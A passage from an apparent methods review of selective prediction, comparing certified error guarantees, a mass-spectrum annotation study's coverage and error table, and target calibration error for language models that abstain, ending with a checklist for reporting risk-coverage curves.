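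Extending such a guarantee to shifted data requires further assumptions. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) assumes that the expected error on any input stays the same and that no kind of input becomes more common by more than a fixed factor. It then needs only unlabelled cases from the new setting. But the changed answers in *Available Guardrails* would violate the first assumption, and unlabelled cases can't reveal the violation.

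### Did the systems meet their targets?

The mass-spectrum study, *When should we trust the annotation?*, calibrated SGR on half of its test spectra with $\delta = 0.1\%$ and measured the error on the other half. The table shows results for an ensemble of transformer networks. A prediction counts as right if the correct molecule is ranked first, except in the last two columns, where it only has to be among the top 20.

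| Target error | Coverage, ranked first | Error | Coverage, top 20 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | – | 15.5% | 6.7% |
| 15% | 1.8% | 5.7% | 32.7% | 12.8% |
| 20% | 5.1% | 13.1% | 42.5% | 17.4% |
| 30% | 8.7% | 24.5% | 64.9% | 28.0% |
| 50% | 18.3% | 47.6% | ~100% | 42.8% |

Every measured error rate is below its target. The margin is widest where few spectra remain. At 1.8% coverage, for example, there are about 158 spectra and nine errors. The method found no acceptable threshold at the 10% target for first place.

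This test is easy in two ways. The 17,556 spectra come from only 2,998 molecules, so unless all of a molecule's spectra go into the same half, the method has already seen many of the molecules in the second half. The benchmark also includes the right molecule in every candidate list. With a real sample, the list may not contain it, and any answer retained from that list would then be wrong.

Phillips and colleagues used no safety margin. For each target, they chose the threshold that answered the most calibration questions while keeping the *observed* error at or below the target. Each data set had 1,000 questions, with about 150 for calibration and 150 for testing. If such a rule accepts 40 answers and two are wrong, the observed error is 5%, but the true rate could be as high as 15%. SGR with $\delta = 5\%$ is much stricter and could not certify a 5% target with 150 calibration questions.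 Its first threshold would retain about 75 answers, and even with no errors among them, the upper limit on the error rate would be 6.5%. The search would then try retaining fewer answers, which raises the limit further.

They measure the result with *target calibration error* (TCE), the average distance between the target $\alpha$ and the error rate on the test questions:

$$\text{TCE} = \text{average over } \alpha \text{ of } \left|R_{\text{test}}(\alpha) - \alpha\right|$$

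The targets run from 5% to 30%. Averaged over four small language models, semantic entropy had a TCE of 0.084 on trivia and 0.109 on biomedical questions, so it typically missed the target by 8 to 11 percentage points. On harder medical questions its TCE was 0.411, the lowest of the four basic scores. For the model Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, the error stayed well above strict targets with entropy alone. Adding a small classifier trained to predict whether the answer is right brought the error closer to the target.

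TCE is a poor measure of safety by itself because it counts an error rate five points below the target as equally bad as one five points above. When a system answers nothing, Phillips and colleagues use its base error rate in place of the error rate on answered questions. On the hard medical questions, Gemma 3 4B got a TCE of 0.657 with six of the seven scores. That is close to the 65-point difference between its base error rate of 82.7% and the average target of 17.5%, so these systems probably refused every question at every target. A reader who saw only the TCE would think they had missed their targets badly. Listing the coverage and test error at each target, as the mass-spectrum study does, avoids this confusion.

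### What a report of a curve should contain

- The number of test cases and errors, the number of separate patients or other sources behind them, and where the labels came from.
- The predictor and the uncertainty score, with the data used to tune each.
- The base error, and the areas for random and oracle rankings of the same predictions.
- How the software computed the area: selective or joint risk, sum or straight lines, range of coverage, treatment of ties, and pooled or averaged folds.
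- A confidence interval for the area and, when comparing scores on the same cases, for the paired difference.
- The number of retained cases and errors at every operating point that the text mentions, with an exact binomial limit.
- The coverage and error that a threshold gave on data not used to choose it, listed separately for each kind of shift.
- What the curve assumes about the referred cases, and the expert's measured error rate on them if anyone has measured it.
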